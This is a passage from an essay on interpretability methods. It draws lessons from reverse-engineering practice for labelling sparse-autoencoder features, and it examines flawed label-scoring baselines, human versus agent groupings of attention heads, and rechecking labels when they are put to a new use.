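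A display needs to show what each result describes, such as when a feature is active or what the feature causes. Interpretability tools also lack a natural place to attach results, because a feature exists only relative to the sparse autoencoder that found it, whereas an instruction keeps the same address in any reverse engineering tool.

### Record how certain a label is

Henry and Peterson found that experienced reverse engineers have difficulty managing their hypotheses. A function's name doesn't show whether the analyst tested their idea of what it does or just guessed. Analysts seem to need a way to record how certain they are, but no one has studied whether those who do so make fewer mistakes.

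Websites such as Neuronpedia already give interpretability researchers scores for labels, and these scores look like a measure of certainty. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined one common score, which comes from a method called fuzzing that is unrelated to the fuzzing of programs. A language model reads the label and a snippet of text with some tokens marked, then answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. A good label should lead to correct answers.

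Chen looked at the stored results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cut the snippets for active features to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so that point was on the middle token 91.3% of the time. The snippets for inactive features almost never had the middle token marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

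The website doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. When Chen placed the marks on the inactive snippets at random, the middle-token rule scored 0.880, which was not significantly better than the language models. But a second rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 regardless of where those marks were. The language models probably didn't cheat in this way, because they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer (16 for each model).

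Labels carry information. When a commercial model predicted features' activity from their labels, on ordinary text cut at random places, its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity. The correlation fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. Chen argues that a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of the best rule that ignores the label. Without that comparison, a score of 0.84 could come from an excellent label or a useless one.

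A short statement of what someone has tested would probably be more useful than a number. The entry for the feature in Karne's study might read "political leaders; fits English and Russian; often inactive in Serbian Cyrillic; no interventions". Writing this takes more effort than typing a name, but researchers could limit it to features that appear in a published argument. Software could fill in much of it, since it already runs the tests.

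### Revise labels by hand after a machine's suggestion

In the study by Basque and colleagues, people who renamed functions more often after reading a model's summary had higher understanding rates, but this is only weak evidence that renaming helps.

In interpretability, revising a feature's label by hand could make the label more accurate and help the researcher understand the feature. There is no evidence on whether it improves understanding. On accuracy, people who annotated sentences for BERT found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, so having a person read the texts doesn't protect against a misleading selection. Revising by hand should make a label more accurate only if the person looks at something the machine didn't see.

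There is some evidence that humans do better at grouping components by function. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a test that needs no labels and applies to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change what the model writes. The researchers measured how well each grouping agreed with the results of such swaps, on a scale from −1 to 1:

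| Circuit | Random groups | Published human groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The human-made groups of heads scored higher than the agent's average on every circuit, though only narrowly on two, and the agent's best run beat them on three. The human scores are low, so the published groups capture only part of what the heads do. The agent used a 2025 model, and newer models may well have closed the gap. In that case, labelling by hand would be worthwhile only if it helps the researcher understand, which nobody has tested.

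### Return to earlier conclusions

It's unclear what interpretability researchers should learn from how often analysts return to code, partly because analysts may go back only to refresh their memory. A result that doesn't fit earlier findings is a better reason to go back. For example, an analyst identified as P02V doubted his list of the program's imports when he saw a call that could load functions missing from that list.

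One revision in interpretability began like this. Researchers had described an attention head in Pythia, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* kept getting results that didn't show this pattern. The researchers then checked 150 other texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This is probably far more than chance, so the label describes a real tendency, but predictions based on it would be wrong more often than right.

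The disagreement was useful because the researchers treated it as a possible fault in the label. Participants in the study for *Explanation Navigator* often discounted conflicting evidence instead. One said that a chart of what had influenced a single prediction "doesn't make sense to me", set it aside and kept the interpretation drawn from the first chart. Brooks expected programmers reading code to behave in much the same way.

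Nobody can recheck every label regularly, so it seems sensible to recheck a label whenever someone puts it to a new use. Karne's results suggest doing so before using a feature found in English text to monitor text in another language, and the BERT results suggest the same for a new kind of document. Rechecking is harder than with a binary, which doesn't change between visits. If researchers train a new sparse autoencoder, the old feature may have no exact counterpart. Even if they find a similar one, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a feature that recurs may still have the wrong label.

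### Why human analysts may be the wrong model

All this assumes that whoever does interpretability works roughly as human analysts do, and AI agents don't. The strongest agents that Doria and colleagues tested matched the top human analysts while rarely going back to earlier code and never renaming anything. GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 finished with no more than 6% of their context in use, so they had room to keep everything they had read. Names, notes and repeat visits may be largely ways of coping with limited human memory, and teaching them to an agent could just slow it down. The results of *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* are consistent with this, since its agent modelled on a human researcher did no better than a single pass over fixed results.

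This is a serious objection to some of the habits, but the two programs in that comparison were small. The replacement model behind the rhyme study had 30 million features. Even with labels of only ten tokens each, listing them would take 300 million tokens, 300 times what fits in a one-million-token context window. An agent at that scale has to choose what to ignore, usually by trusting labels it hasn't checked. Doria and colleagues themselves expect agents on larger programs to need selective retrieval, a lasting record of their analysis and a way to backtrack when the evidence calls for it, which is close to what human analysts already do.

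The habits that concern evidence don't depend on memory. An agent that read only Quora questions would misinterpret neuron 221 just as a person would, however well it remembered them. So on a small problem an agent could probably do without renaming and frequent rereading, but it would still need to test suggestive signs on new material and record which tests a label has passed. People who rely on the agent's conclusions would need that record too, since they can't consult its context.
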